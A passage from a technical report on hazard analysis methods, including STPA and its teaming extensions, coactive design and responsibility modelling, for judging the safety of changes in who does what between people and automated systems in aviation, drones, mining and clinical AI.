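| How the command goes wrong | Example for "break off the landing" |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives it | The pilot continues the landing with a vehicle on the pad |
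| Somebody gives it | The pilot breaks off when there is too little fuel to reach another site |
| The timing or order is wrong | The pilot breaks off when the aircraft is too low to climb away |
| It lasts too long or stops too soon | The pilot ends the climb before the aircraft is clear of the buildings |

The same list works for people who oversee software. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) applies it to a program that can request a human audit of a suspicious solution from an AI model. The unsafe control actions include never requesting the audit, requesting it after the solution has run, and keeping the request open so long that it causes a bottleneck.

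Finally, analysts write loss scenarios, which explain how each unsafe control action could occur. For instance, the pilot may continue the landing because glare hides the vehicle. Analysts also look for reasons why a correct command might have no effect. One error that Bhattacharyya and colleagues found in their co-pilot would be an example, since the co-pilot ignored the pilot's selection after an aborted landing.

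*Defining Collaborative Control Interactions Using Systems Theory* (Kopeikin, Leveson and Neogi, 2023) gives an example with two controllers: a program that proposes courses of action for a fleet of drones, and a human operator who approves them. The unsafe control action is approving a plan too late, when it no longer serves the mission. In the paper's scenario, the program updates its plan so often that the operator never stops reviewing. Someone who looked only at the operator might conclude that the operator was slow and miss the effect of the frequent updates.

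The designers then turn the results into constraints. For the landing, one constraint is that whoever can abort it must learn of an obstruction while the aircraft can still climb away. The designers might meet this constraint with a camera, a call from the ground, or a rule about how early the pilot has to check the pad.

### Redrawing the control structure

In STPA, a role change appears as a change to the arrows in the control structure diagram. Suppose the designers let the co-pilot break off a landing, which only the pilot could do before. They draw a new control arrow from the co-pilot to the aircraft. The co-pilot now needs feedback about the pad, and the pilot needs feedback about what the co-pilot has just done. If the designers find no arrow that brings the co-pilot feedback about the pad, they have discovered that the co-pilot would be deciding without it.

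They also have to repeat the third and fourth steps for the commands they did not reassign. For example, the pilot may still be responsible for "Choose another landing site", but may now have to choose after an unexpected climb.

Analysts can begin before anyone has decided who will do what. They first list the responsibilities, which here are finding out whether the pad is clear, deciding whether to land, choosing another site, and flying the aircraft there. Each of the four has two possible holders, which gives 16 allocations. The constraint about learning of an obstruction in time applies to all 16, but each could violate it differently.

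The MIT team in NASA's programme took a similar approach to city air taxis. According to Neogi and colleagues, it assigned responsibilities to the pilot or operator without committing to one way of controlling the aircraft. It could then examine several proposed schemes, including Unified Controls and EZ Fly, which differ in how much of the flying the pilot does directly. WMC gets the same advantage from modelling work separately from agents, but the MIT team's approach gives it to analysts earlier, before they know how long any task will take.

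### Teams of controllers

Ordinary STPA can already handle some problems between controllers, such as conflicting control actions and missing communication, which Thomas includes among the causes to look for. Kopeikin and colleagues argue that analysts need more systematic guidance when controllers work as a team, and their extension, STPA-Teaming, provides it. They first describe the structure of an interaction along seven dimensions.

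| Dimension | Possible values |
|---|---|
| Types of controllers | Two people, a person and a machine, or two machines |
| Hierarchy | One supervises the other, they are peers, or a mixture |
| Intent | Cooperative, mixed or adversarial |
| Connectivity | Every controller can reach every other, only some can, or none can |
| Information exchange | They send messages, observe each other, or have to predict each other |
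| Roles and responsibilities | Prescribed, changing, or improvised |
| Origins | Designed together, or first meeting in operation |

The structure influences how the controllers behave together, and Kopeikin and colleagues describe this behavior with nine dynamics. The examples below are this report's own, and several come from systems in earlier sections.

| Dynamic | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
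| Lateral coordination | Controllers arrange their actions with each other | Two aircraft's collision avoidance systems agree which one climbs |
| Mutually closing control loops | One controller supplies what another needs to control something | The co-pilot watches the sensors while the pilot watches the pad |
| Cognitive alignment | Controllers keep their pictures of the situation consistent | Pilot and co-pilot both register that GPS is unreliable |
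| Shared authority | More than one controller can give a command | Pilot and co-pilot can both break off a landing |
| Transfer of authority | A command passes from one controller to another | One remote operator hands a delivery drone to the next |
| Dynamic authority | What a controller is allowed to do changes during operation | The co-pilot may switch sensors after five seconds without an answer |
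| Dynamic hierarchy | Supervision changes hands | A formation gets a new leader in flight |
| Dynamic membership | Controllers join or leave | Another drone joins a swarm |
| Dynamic connectivity | Links between controllers appear or disappear | An air taxi loses its radio link |

Designers can use the list to see what kind of change they are making. For example, the five-second timeout in the newer co-pilot turns fixed authority into dynamic authority, even though it looks like a small setting. The pilot and the co-pilot then have to agree on whose decision it currently is, as well as on which sensor is bad.

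To see how common these dynamics are, Kopeikin and colleagues classified 101 interactions described in the aerospace literature. Some were in service, such as drone light shows and automatic systems that stop aircraft from hitting the ground. Others were concepts or prototypes, such as ground stations that assist an airliner with a single pilot. All nine dynamics appeared in the sample, and the systems not yet in service tended to have more of them. The new systems with machine controllers were also structured more like human teams than the existing ones were.

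The researchers warn that the sample does not represent aerospace systems in general. They found most of the systems while reading about teaming, so the sample probably favours elaborate ones. A concept paper can also describe shared or changing authority that engineers later drop because they cannot make it safe or affordable. The survey is better evidence that designers want these dynamics than that future aircraft will have them.

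### Unsafe combinations of commands

An analyst who checks one controller at a time can miss a danger that depends on what two controllers do together. STPA-Teaming therefore includes a search for unsafe combinations of control actions. If two controllers can each give two commands, there are 2⁴ = 16 combinations of giving and not giving them. Kopeikin and colleagues put these in a table and look for a context in which each row would be hazardous. They use a second, eight-row table for timing, such as one controller ending its command before the other starts.

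The rows help analysts find four kinds of trouble with authority:

- Gaps, in which nobody gives a necessary command.
- Overlaps, in which several controllers act on the same thing.
- Transfers that go wrong.
- Mismatches, such as those between authority and responsibility.

An invented example shows how an allocation changes the list. A tiltrotor is approaching the pad, and the only command is "break off the landing". In one allocation, only the pilot can give it. In the other, the co-pilot has a camera for detecting obstructions, and either the pilot or the co-pilot can give the command.

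| What happens | Only the pilot can give the command | Either can give it |
|---|---|---|
| Neither acts, and the pad is blocked | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Only the pilot acts, and the pad is blocked | Safe if in time | Safe if in time |
| Only the co-pilot acts, and the pad is blocked | Cannot happen | Safe if in time |
| Only the co-pilot acts, but the pad is clear and fuel is low | Cannot happen | Unsafe |
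| Both act, and choose different ways out | Cannot happen | Unsafe |
| One starts the climb and the other takes over | Cannot happen | Unsafe if both steer or neither does |

Letting the co-pilot act adds three unsafe combinations and removes none. It also changes the causes of the combination in the first row. If the pilot overlooks a blocked pad, the camera may now detect the blockage in time to avoid a touchdown. But the pilot may also check the pad less carefully and leave the decision to the co-pilot.

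The second allocation has the longer list but could still be the safer one. If pilots often overlook obstructions and the camera seldom makes a mistake, the new dangers may be a small price to pay. STPA gives no probabilities, so designers cannot choose between allocations by counting rows. What they get from the list is the set of constraints that the new allocation needs:

- The co-pilot checks the fuel before it breaks off a landing.
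- Only one controller sets the escape route at any time.
- A controller keeps steering until the other confirms that it has taken over.

If the pilot remains responsible for the decision, there is also a mismatch, because the pilot would have to judge the co-pilot's reason for climbing while the aircraft is already climbing. The display therefore has to show that reason at once.

### Keeping the number of combinations manageable

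With *n* controllers that can each give *m* commands, there are 2^(*nm*) combinations of commands given and not given. If each controller has four commands, three controllers have 4,096 combinations and five have more than a million, too many for a team to discuss individually. Kopeikin's 2024 doctoral thesis, *System-Theoretic Safety Analysis for Teams of Collaborative Controllers*, uses an algorithm that examines combinations in abstract form and automates part of the work.

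In a simplified case with two controllers and two commands, each controller may or may not give each command, which makes 16 combinations. Abstraction reduces these to four groups because the analyst first considers only whether anyone gives each command, not who gives it.

| Given by anyone on the team | Detailed combinations in the group |
|---|---|
| Neither command | 1 |
| Only the first command | 3 |
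| Only the second command | 3 |
| Both commands | 9 |

If the only dangerous group is the one in which the team gives the first command without the second, the analyst can examine its three detailed combinations and set aside the other 13.

The abstraction that makes this saving possible can also hide dangers. "Someone gave the command" covers a command from one controller or from two, so an analyst who stopped there would miss the pilot and co-pilot choosing different escape routes. Neogi and colleagues describe how the MIT researchers recover such dangers by refining the combinations again with the nine dynamics in mind. Analysts therefore need to know which dynamics the new allocation introduces before they decide what to discard.

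Analysts then look for reasons the controllers might produce each unsafe combination, starting with each controller's own reasoning, then the dynamics between controllers, and then other causes such as faulty feedback. In the landing example, both controllers might act because neither knew the other had already started the climb.

The MIT researchers applied STPA-Teaming to crewed aircraft working with uncrewed ones, where a human pilot and the uncrewed aircraft share mission tasks. Kopeikin reports that it revealed causes that an earlier hazard analysis of the same system had not found. This is encouraging, but the method's inventor also carried out the new analysis, and a second analysis of a complicated system often finds something new. A stronger test would give independent teams equal time with ordinary STPA and with STPA-Teaming.

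In this method, Kopeikin links each result to the design decision behind it, such as the decision to let two controllers share a command. These links are especially useful for what-if analysis because designers who later change a decision know which scenarios to reconsider and do not have to start the analysis again.

### Scenarios that never entered the model

STPA+, from the Iowa State researchers in NASA's programme, is meant to catch dangerous scenarios that a formal model leaves out. *A new safety-guided design methodology to complement model-based safety analysis* (Sun and Fleming, 2022) adds that an unsafe design can also pass a proof if the properties being checked do not express the hazard. The case of two sensors with the same error showed that the tiltrotor model had both problems.

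Sun and Fleming see two weaknesses in ordinary STPA. First, analysts need an existing design to draw the control structure from, and their drawing may not match the model that the proof specialists use. Second, STPA gives analysts less help in finding the causes of a hazardous scenario. With STPA+, analysts produce the design model itself, in three parts.

The first part turns a hazard into limits on behaviour, including limits on when an action may start and stop. In Sun and Fleming's example, a car merging into traffic must start before it gets too close to the end of the lane, and only when there is a safe opening. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an opening appears in three seconds and the car has to start merging within six. An automated car that decides within one second can merge. If the designers change the roles so that the driver has to approve the merge, and the driver needs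 seven seconds to look and answer, the approval comes too late for the car to merge safely.

The car could ask the driver earlier, but then the opening might close before the driver answers. STPA+ also includes this case, as a decision that was safe when made but became unsafe afterwards.

In the second part, designers set limits on how the controlled system can behave and write down the assumptions behind each limit. Sun and Fleming consider an electric aircraft descending at a constant angle. The permitted angles depend on the assumptions that the battery has enough charge, the crosswind stays below a limit, the payload is light enough, the local elevation is low enough, and the landing site is operating normally. In an emergency, the site may open a backup pad that requires a steeper descent, and the last assumption then fails.

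A team that did this for the tiltrotor would have to write something like "two sensors that agree are correct, assuming that they do not share an error". Seeing the assumption written down might prompt somebody to ask about a shared error. The procedure cannot guarantee that anyone will ask, because somebody still has to recognise that trusting the agreement involves an assumption.

The third part is a template for a controller, which may be a person, a machine or a team. The controller has to decide what is currently safe, choose a target within those limits, and act to reach it. Sun and Fleming examine how each decision could go wrong. There may be no safe option, a safe choice may become unsafe, the decision may come too late, or a delay may change its effect. The full template has 33 main sub-decisions and 12 supporting ones.

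Sun and Fleming write that a controller built from the template would automatically address every safety-critical scenario that involves no component failure. That is a large claim for a method they illustrate with short examples. They also leave errors in the controller's own calculations to other research. For now, the template is more useful as a checklist of what a new role holder has to decide and how quickly.

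### Operators who swap roles

Pennington, Johnson and colleagues (2024) describe another variant, STPA-Coordination, which focuses on how separate decision-makers coordinate. Analysts examine nine elements of coordination, including authority, communication, predictability and common understanding. In *Engineering Safe Human-Autonomy Teaming in Swarm Drone Simulator Applications*, Stensrud, Valaker and colleagues (2026) used it to study people training to operate drone swarms at the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment.

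Two operators manage up to three drones. The mission operator assigns tasks and monitors what the drones find, and the vehicle operator handles launches, landings and batteries. They swap roles during the five-day course. The analysis covers two sessions held on 1 February 2024. Strong gusts cut one short, and the operators completed the other in poor visibility under low cloud.

Operators sometimes could not tell whether a message from their partner was an order or a suggestion, particularly around a swap, and this delayed tasks. Alerts such as "new detection" occasionally overwhelmed them, so they missed other cues. They were also unsure which sensors the drones would prioritize and how long a drone would stay on a task. The drones' fallback procedures worked reliably, so these were problems of coordination between parts that each worked.

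The researchers propose that the interface should show more clearly who has command authority, and that training should include more scenarios in which the situation changes. The confusion over orders arises during a swap, when the two operators may understand the control structure differently. Diagrams of the structure before and after the swap would not reveal this confusion, because both can be clear. This supports analysing handovers in their own right.

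Stensrud and colleagues also write that adding the analysis to simulator training improved coordination. They observed two sessions but did not compare the operators with others who trained without the analysis, so they have not yet shown this improvement.

### Comparisons with other methods

*A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015) compared STPA with the two best-known older methods, fault tree analysis and failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA). In fault tree analysis, analysts start from a hazard and work back to the combinations of events that could cause it. In FMEA, they start from the ways each component can fail and work forward to the consequences.

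The participants were 21 students in three groups of seven. Each group used a different method on each of three systems: a train door controller, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision avoidance system. After training, they had two hours per task to find safety requirements for the software.

| Average result | Fault tree analysis | FMEA | STPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all requirements found ("recall") | 23% | 33% | 44% |
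| Share of requirement types found ("coverage") | 40% | 63% | 70% |
| Time | 88 minutes | 94 minutes | 116 minutes |

STPA took 23% longer than FMEA and yielded 36% more requirements. The STPA groups needed nearly all of the two-hour limit, which may have restricted their analysis.

The recall figures are less impressive than they look. The three averages add up to exactly 100%, which suggests that Abdulkhaleq and Wagner divided each method's total by the sum of all three lists. They had no independent list of the requirements each system needed, so a group could raise its recall by writing down more requirements, including unimportant ones. Coverage is harder to inflate, and STPA's lead over FMEA on that measure was small. Only one group used each method on each system, so all the figures in the table come from nine student group reports.

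A more demanding test is whether analysts find the right risks and find them again later. Hulme, Stanton and colleagues (2022) measured both for STPA and two other whole-system methods in *Testing the reliability and validity of risk assessment methods*. STPA again produced the most risks, but its reliability and validity were only weak to moderate, and the three methods did not differ significantly. The results of both experiments are consistent with STPA helping analysts write long lists whose contents vary considerably.

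If the same analyst gets different results on different days, a difference between the lists for two allocations in a what-if analysis may come from the analyst rather than the role change. It would be safer to have the same people analyse both allocations side by side, command by command, and to have a second team repeat the work.

Results also depend on what the analysts know about people. Harrington (2025), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of Sociotechnical Systems*, argues that engineers without training in human factors can miss important unsafe interactions, partly because they assume that being human qualifies them to analyse human behaviour. Harrington proposes prompts, based on research into human behaviour, that guide analysts through the possible causes of a person's unsafe action, and demonstrates them in a case study of medical tests sold without a prescription in the United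 States. The prompts could make analyses more thorough, but a single case study cannot show whether different analysts would reach the same results.

A team with a long list of unsafe control actions has to decide which to deal with first. *A Structured Framework for Prioritizing Unsafe Control Actions in STPA* (2025), which the UK Civil Aviation Authority funded, proposes a way to rank them and tries it on electric aircraft that take off vertically. STPA doesn't produce probabilities, but this matters less early on, because designers of a completely new allocation have little data from which to calculate them. The team needs another method later, when it has to show that an accident is sufficiently unlikely.

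Hassall, Seligmann and colleagues tested STPA with mining practitioners in *Human-system integration risk assessment for automation in mining*. They held three one-day workshops in 2021, each with eight or nine participants. The workshops covered self-driving haul trucks, automated underground coal cutting and a remotely controlled coal processing plant. Participants tried four methods at each workshop and rated them from 1 to 5.

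| Method | Focus | Ease of learning | Effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAZID | Open discussion of hazards | 3.78 | 3.78 |
| FMECA | Component failures, ranked by importance | 3.63 | 3.70 |
| SAfER | How people make decisions | 3.50 | 3.96 |
| STPA | Control and feedback | 3.25 | 3.83 |

The four methods yielded similar information, and the differences in effectiveness are too small to show which is best. The researchers have no ratings from after the haul truck workshop, so the scores come from at most 17 people. Participants also always used STPA last in the day, with little more than an hour to learn and apply it, which may have made it seem harder.

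Participants particularly liked the control diagram, because drawing it together got everyone to agree on how the people and machines interacted. Hassall and colleagues concluded that no single method was enough. They suggested starting with the diagram, using a more familiar method to find and rank the failures, and then examining how operators would make decisions.

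## Structured reviews of who does what and how it can fail

The diagram that the mining practitioners liked shows who controls what, but not who could help when the person or machine in control does a task badly. A design team can study who could help on paper, with a few experts, before it has a model to run. Paper reviews can also cover the people who build and supply a machine, and the moments when the machine and its operator exchange information.

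### Who could do each task, and who could help

Interdependence analysis is part of coactive design, a method for designing machines that work closely with people. Reviewers start with a list of tasks, a description of the team, and the conditions in which it will work. They split each task into subtasks and note what each one requires, such as seeing an object or deciding what to do about it. They choose a team member to perform each subtask, rate that performer's ability, and rate how much the other team members could help. Repeating this with a different performer gives them two versions of the team to compare.

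The ratings use four colours, which mean different things for performers and supporters.

| Colour | Performer | Supporter |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Can do the subtask | Could make the work more efficient |
| Yellow | Can do it, but not with perfect reliability | Could make the work more reliable |
| Orange | Has some of the ability, but not enough | Has to help |
| Red | Cannot do it | Cannot help |

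The supporter ratings distinguish help the team needs from help it could do without. A robot that can lift 50 pounds needs help with anything heavier. A robot that usually recognises a coffee mug can work alone, but it is more reliable when a person corrects its mistakes.

The next table applies the method to the tiltrotor, whose designers are considering a co-pilot that switches sensors by itself. The ratings are illustrative.

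| Subtask | Pilot performs | Co-pilot supports | Co-pilot performs | Pilot supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the three positions | Orange | Orange | Green | Red |
| Judge which position is true | Yellow | Yellow | Yellow | Yellow |
| Switch to another sensor | Green | Green | Green | Red |
| Check the new position | Yellow | Yellow | Orange | Orange |

A pilot who is landing cannot keep comparing three positions, so the co-pilot has to help. Neither is fully reliable at judging which position is correct, because the pilot may be unable to see the ground and the co-pilot may trust two sensors that share an error. After the switch to a new sensor, the co-pilot can confirm that it agrees with another one, but only the pilot can compare the new position with the view outside.

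The performer columns show that the co-pilot is at least as good as the pilot at three of the four subtasks, but if the co-pilot makes the switch alone and the pilot has no part in the work, nobody can complete the final check. Only the last column shows this problem, so a designer who reads just the performer columns would miss it. Reviewers can also choose the performer separately for each subtask, as in the original cockpit, where the co-pilot compares the positions, the pilot judges them, and the co-pilot makes the switch.

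For each kind of help they keep, reviewers write down what team members must be able to observe, predict and direct. To help with the final check, the pilot must see the old and new positions, know when the co-pilot is about to switch, and be able to restore the old sensor. The display should provide only the information needed for this, because too much can be as harmful as too little.

The developers of coactive design used these tables to prepare for the Virtual Robotics Challenge, a 2013 DARPA competition in which teams remotely operated a simulated humanoid robot. In one task, the robot had to pick up a hose, attach it to a spigot and turn on a valve. The developers tried to automate the grasp by replaying a recorded series of movements. Their table rated the robot as unable to verify its own grasp, and the operator could not verify it during the replay either. After many failures, they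 let the operator preview each step, and later also change, repeat or skip steps. The team used about 50 recorded sequences over five runs of the task. Eight sequences failed, and the team recovered every time.

The developers won the competition with 52 of 60 possible points, and the next team scored 39. The score does not show how much the tables contributed, because the teams also differed in their software and operators. The trouble with the hose is more informative, because the problem was evident from the table but the developers changed the automation only after repeated failures. A team therefore needs to reread its tables every time it changes an allocation, and to keep the ratings current. For example, the remote operator could not see the hose until the developers added video to the display.

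### Who is responsible for what

An interdependence table covers the people and machines that do the work. It omits those who trained the machine, supplied its data or approved its use, even though their mistakes can create extra work for the operator. *What's my role?* (Ryan, Porter and colleagues, 2024) includes them in the review, using models built from statements of the form "Actor (A) is responsible for Occurrence (O)".

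An actor can be a person, an institution or an AI system. An occurrence is a decision, an action or an omission, and an asterisk marks it if the actor is an AI system. "Responsible" can have four senses, which the York researchers take from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart:

| Sense | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Role | Having the tasks, duties and obligations that come with a role |
| Causal | Being a cause of what happened |
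| Legal | Having to pay compensation, obey a legal order or face punishment |
| Moral | Deserving praise or blame |

Role responsibility includes what IJtsma and colleagues call authority, so an AI system can have it. Suppose a system responsible for warning a car's safety driver about pedestrians warns too late, the driver brakes too late, and the car hits someone. The system is causally responsible, but it cannot be morally or legally responsible. The driver can be both, even though the late warning contributed to the late braking.

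The reviewers should include specialists in the system's field, its software, safety and law. They list the people, institutions and AI systems involved in operating the system, then work back to those involved in developing it. In the diagram, rectangles represent occurrences, and document symbols represent resources such as a database or a prediction. Arrows show who is responsible for an occurrence, and in which sense. Other links show that one actor uses a resource, is subordinate to another actor, or acts in another's place. A general "association" link covers the remaining connections.

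Ryan and colleagues demonstrate the method on a predictor they are developing for people with type 2 diabetes. During a consultation, it rates the patient's risk of a complication, such as a heart attack, within the next six months as high or low. It also lists the facts about the patient that most influenced the rating, such as body mass index. The clinician decides on the treatment and can disagree with the rating.

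The initial diagram already showed some gaps. Many unnamed clinical staff had maintained the training database over the years, and many software developers had contributed to the tools. The diagram had a box for good practice in AI development but no actor responsible for it, because medicine had no established guidance specific to AI.

The reviewers then apply seven guidewords to each occurrence and consider how any problem could affect safety. The guidewords follow the example of hazard and operability studies (HAZOP), which chemical engineers and others use to think of ways a process could go wrong. The questions below show how each guideword might apply to the predictor.

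| Guideword | Meaning | Example question |
|---|---|---|
| Insufficient | Someone does it, but not fully | Does the training database cover all kinds of patients? |
| Misassigned | The wrong actor has it | Is a busy clinician the right person to track the predictor's accuracy over several years? |
| Overloaded | An actor has too much to do | Can the clinician check the prediction within one consultation? |
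| Duplicated | Two actors do the same thing and may conflict | What happens if the clinician and the predictor rate the risk differently? |
| Missing | Nobody does it | Who tests the software tools? |
| Early or late | It happens at the wrong time or in the wrong order | Could the prediction arrive after the clinician has chosen a treatment? |
| Incorrect | Someone does it wrongly | Could a false "low" lead to the wrong treatment? |

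The researchers used the guidewords to trace problems from development to the consultation. If the database has missing values, the predictor may perform poorly for the patients whose values are missing, and a clinician who relies on it may choose the wrong treatment. The researchers therefore gave the AI developer the new task of assessing data quality. If the developer neglected this task, the clinician would probably be blamed for the wrong treatment even though the developer was at fault. Someone also needed to assess the software tools, because a bug could affect predictions in the same way.

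Other remedies gave the clinician more to do. Four of the seven rows that Ryan and colleagues published from their analysis rely on the clinician's expertise to compensate for a wrong, disputed or poorly explained prediction. The researchers conclude that the predictor could lengthen consultations and increase the clinician's burden. They fear that clinicians could become "liability sinks", blamed for errors that began elsewhere.

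None of the seven rows has the guideword "overloaded". The overload appears only when somebody adds up what all the remedies require of one person. The published rows do not list who carries out each remedy, and a column for that would make the adding easier. Reviewers should also apply the guidewords to the remedies. Four rows rely on the predictor's explanations to help the clinician, but according to another row, the explanations may add little insight.

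### Reassigning one task in the diabetes clinic

Suppose that the clinic lets the predictor order a heart scan by itself whenever it rates a patient's risk as high. Previously, only the clinician could order one. The diagram changes in several places:

- The role arrow for "order a heart scan" now comes from the predictor, and the occurrence gains an asterisk.
- The scan order becomes a resource that the scanning department and the clinician both use.
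- The clinician keeps the duty of care, because the predictor cannot have a moral obligation.
- Somebody needs a new task, reviewing the automatic orders.

The clinician is now responsible for orders that the predictor places, which is an authority-responsibility mismatch. An error in the training data can also now lead to a scan without anyone having considered the case. In the original diagram, such an error could affect treatment only through the clinician's decision.

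The guidewords help reviewers look for less obvious effects. "Duplicated" might prompt them to ask whether the clinician and the predictor could both order a scan. "Missing" might prompt them to notice a more serious problem, which is that if the predictor wrongly rates a patient's risk as low, the clinician may take the absence of an automatic order as a sign that the patient does not need a scan. Although the clinic reassigned only the ordering of scans for high-risk patients, the change also affects patients the predictor does not rate as high-risk.

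Ryan and colleagues acknowledge that they have yet to show that their models help people find and solve real responsibility problems. Experts have reviewed the work, and the analysis uncovered missing roles and tasks. They could also compare the model with a real incident, but causing one would be unethical. They used the notation to analyse a fatal crash of a self-driving test car in Tempe, Arizona, but they already knew what had gone wrong. In the diabetes analysis, they try to anticipate problems, but they know the predictor well because they are building it. Outsiders might overlook weaknesses that are obvious to its builders, or question things the builders take for granted.

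### What can go wrong in each exchange

The York diagram shows that a clinician uses a prediction, but not how the clinician notices, interprets and acts on it. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), of the engineering consultancy Synoptix, examine these steps in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*. "Left shifting" means moving tests and analysis earlier in development.

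The method describes the person and the machine as two loops, in which each agent observes the situation, orients itself by interpreting what it observes, decides what to do, and acts. The loops may run at very different speeds. They interact wherever an action in one loop gives the other agent something to observe. Reviewers start with a description of the work, draw the paired loops, and list these points of interaction. They then ask how each interaction could fail, adapt the general failures to the application, and trace each one back to its causes and forward to its effects.

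The worked example is set at an invented airport where an AI system recommends changes to the landing order. The example was inspired by a real incident in December 2023, in which a Boeing 787 had declared a fuel emergency and a chance to land it sooner was lost while the controller was dealing with a complex situation and a high workload. In the example, an aircraft asks to make an unplanned landing. The controller and the AI system each work out where to fit it in, and the controller then follows one of the two plans.

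The reviewers ask six general questions about failures in the machine's output. The examples are illustrative, except for a recommendation that changes too often, which Larwood and colleagues also consider.

| Quality | General question | Possible failure at the airport |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | How likely is an acceptable response? | The recommended order leaves too little space between two aircraft |
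| Bias | Do the unacceptable responses follow a pattern? | The system keeps delaying small aircraft |
| Variability | Does the same input always produce the same response? | Two identical requests produce different orders |
| Stability | Does a small change in the input change the response a lot? | The order changes whenever an aircraft speeds up slightly |
| Uncertainty | How does the system handle and report confidence? | A rough estimate of fuel looks as certain as a measured position |
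| Robustness | Does performance decline gradually in unusual conditions? | The recommendations become useless in rare weather |

The reviewers also consider that the person may not use the output as its designer intended. They look at disuse (ignoring the output), misuse (which includes relying on it without understanding it) and abuse.

Larwood and colleagues trace the effects of a recommendation that the controller cannot understand in time. If this happens repeatedly, the controller may stop looking at the recommendations, including the good ones, which is disuse. The controller may also accept a recommendation without understanding it, which is misuse. They find two possible causes of the failure. The system may be working with data from the edge of the conditions it was designed for, or small changes in the traffic may keep altering the recommended order.

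Because the same failure can lead to either disuse or misuse, a remedy for one could make the other worse. Training that encourages controllers to trust the system, for example, might reduce disuse but increase misuse. It would be safer to make the recommendations easier to understand or to remove the causes of the failure. One way to deal with constant changes is hysteresis, in which the system changes its output only after the input has moved by a clear margin. For instance, the system might recommend a new order only if it saves at least two minutes of total delay. The designers would need an exception for a fuel emergency, in which total delay is the wrong measure.

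The method is especially helpful for examining changes in who makes the final decision. Suppose the airport lets the AI system put its landing order into effect after 30 seconds unless the controller objects. The controller still receives the same recommendation, so the point of interaction looks unchanged, but ignoring the recommendation now means accepting it. Disuse, which previously left the controller's own plan in place, now has the same effect as misuse, because aircraft land in an order that nobody has understood.

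Larwood and colleagues do not report a test with controllers, so their analysis shows that disuse and misuse could happen but not how common either would be. They also give no fixed procedure for tracing failures, leaving this to analysts who know the system. Much of the tracing resembles the search for loss scenarios in STPA. A team that already uses STPA could add the six questions to its list of prompts, since the questions cover AI weaknesses that a general hazard analysis might miss.

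### A simpler version for teams without specialists

Many design teams have no expert in human factors, the study of how people work with technology. *Design principles for digital assistants and HF assessment methodology* (2023), from the EU-funded aviation project SafeTeam, offers them a simplified framework for changing an existing system. The framework borrows from coactive design.

The designers first draw the current work as a tree of tasks, using a different colour for each person or machine. They then redraw the tree with the new allocation and discuss its effects. For example, they ask whether the change removes a task that used to keep someone informed. Finally, they copy the new and affected tasks into a table and add the risks and possible remedies.

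The published example is a cockpit assistant that predicts whether an approach will become unstable, for instance because the aircraft is too fast. The assistant has two new tasks, collecting data and making the prediction. The table also lists five existing tasks that the prediction affects, including monitoring airspeed and announcing deviations. None of the five went to a different agent, so a list of reassigned tasks would have omitted them.

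The pilot who monitors the approach could become complacent. A false alarm could cause an unnecessary go-around, in which the crew breaks off the landing and climbs away, and a missed alarm could make a dangerous approach seem safe. The table lists training and suitable alert limits as remedies for the monitoring tasks, but the remedy for the false predictions is still "to be decided".

SafeTeam hopes that the framework will achieve 80% of the results of fuller methods for 20% of the cost. These figures come from a rule of thumb, not a measurement, and in 2023 the project described the final version as "still untested". Beller, Bjurling and colleagues later tested the assistant with airline pilots, who flew 24 approaches in a simulator (*Human-machine collaboration in destabilized approaches*, 2025). The results supported its safety benefits, especially in getting pilots to go around when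 an approach was unstable, but it did not fully prevent avoidable go-arounds when the aircraft was approaching fast.

Beller and colleagues conclude that the prediction model in particular needs more work. The 2023 table had no remedy for this part of the design, so the paper review had identified a real weakness. This only modestly supports the framework, because most engineers would expect a predictor to make some mistakes. The trial evaluated the assistant, not the framework, so it cannot show whether the designers would have done worse without the framework.

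### Whether different reviewers find the same problems

Paper reviews need few resources, and designers get the results while the design is still easy to change. But the evidence for these methods consists mostly of examples from the people who developed them, and none of the publications measures whether a second group of reviewers would find the same problems. A second group might not, since STPA gives analysts more detailed steps and its reliability was still only weak to moderate when Hulme and colleagues tested it.

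A design team can make a rough check by asking two groups to review the same allocation separately. Suppose one group finds 12 problems and the other finds 10, with 6 in common. Together they have found 16 different problems and agree on 6 of them, or 38%. The overlap also provides an estimate of the total number of problems:

12 × 10 / 6 = 20.

The second group found half of the first group's 12 problems. If it also found half of all the problems in the design, there are 20, including four that neither group found. This estimate is likely to be too low, because both groups tend to find the obvious problems and miss the subtle ones.

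For a what-if analysis, both groups should review the old and the new allocation, but in opposite orders. If everyone reviewed the new allocation second, they might find more problems in it simply because they had become better at finding them.

Researchers could also test reviewers on a design with known faults. Bhattacharyya and colleagues found five faults in the design of their automated co-pilot, and reviewers who haven't been told about them could examine the original version. The guideword "missing" might lead them to ask what happens if the co-pilot does not respond to the pilot's selection after an aborted landing, which was one of the faults. No guideword is likely to reveal the gap in the throttle rules, so a team would still need proofs or software tests to find errors like that. But a review on paper might catch the faults in the exchange between pilot and co-pilot before anyone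 writes the software.

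## Trials with people in simulators

In a human-in-the-loop trial, real operators work with a simulated or prototype system, ideally under both the old division of roles and the new one. Reviewers can discuss on paper whether a pilot would notice that the co-pilot had switched sensors, but they need to watch pilots fly the approach to find out. Real operators may get bored, follow professional habits, or ignore rules that seem pointless, and most models leave this out. Trials are slow and expensive, so a design team can try only a few versions of a change in a few situations.

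### Setting up a comparison

To test the tiltrotor change, pilots would fly the same approach in the original cockpit, where the co-pilot asks before it switches sensors, and in the changed one, where it switches without asking. Half the pilots would start with each version, because people improve with practice.

Some approaches would be normal, and in others the GPS would fail. In at least one, the lidar and the inertial unit would share an error, causing the co-pilot to reject a correct GPS position. A pilot who has been surprised by a shared error will look for it on every later flight, so each pilot can be surprised only once. The team therefore has to compare different pilots in the two cockpits, which requires more pilots.

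The most direct measures are errors and response times, such as how far from the pad the aircraft ends up and how long the pilot takes to restore the right sensor. Workload usually comes from a questionnaire. In the widely used NASA Task Load Index, people rate the mental demand of the work, its time pressure, their effort and several other aspects. Another questionnaire, the Situation Awareness Rating Technique, covers how well people feel they know what is going on. Its score is

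*understanding − (demand on attention − supply of attention)*.

Both questionnaires record opinions, so a trial also needs a measure of what the pilot actually noticed.

### What small numbers can show

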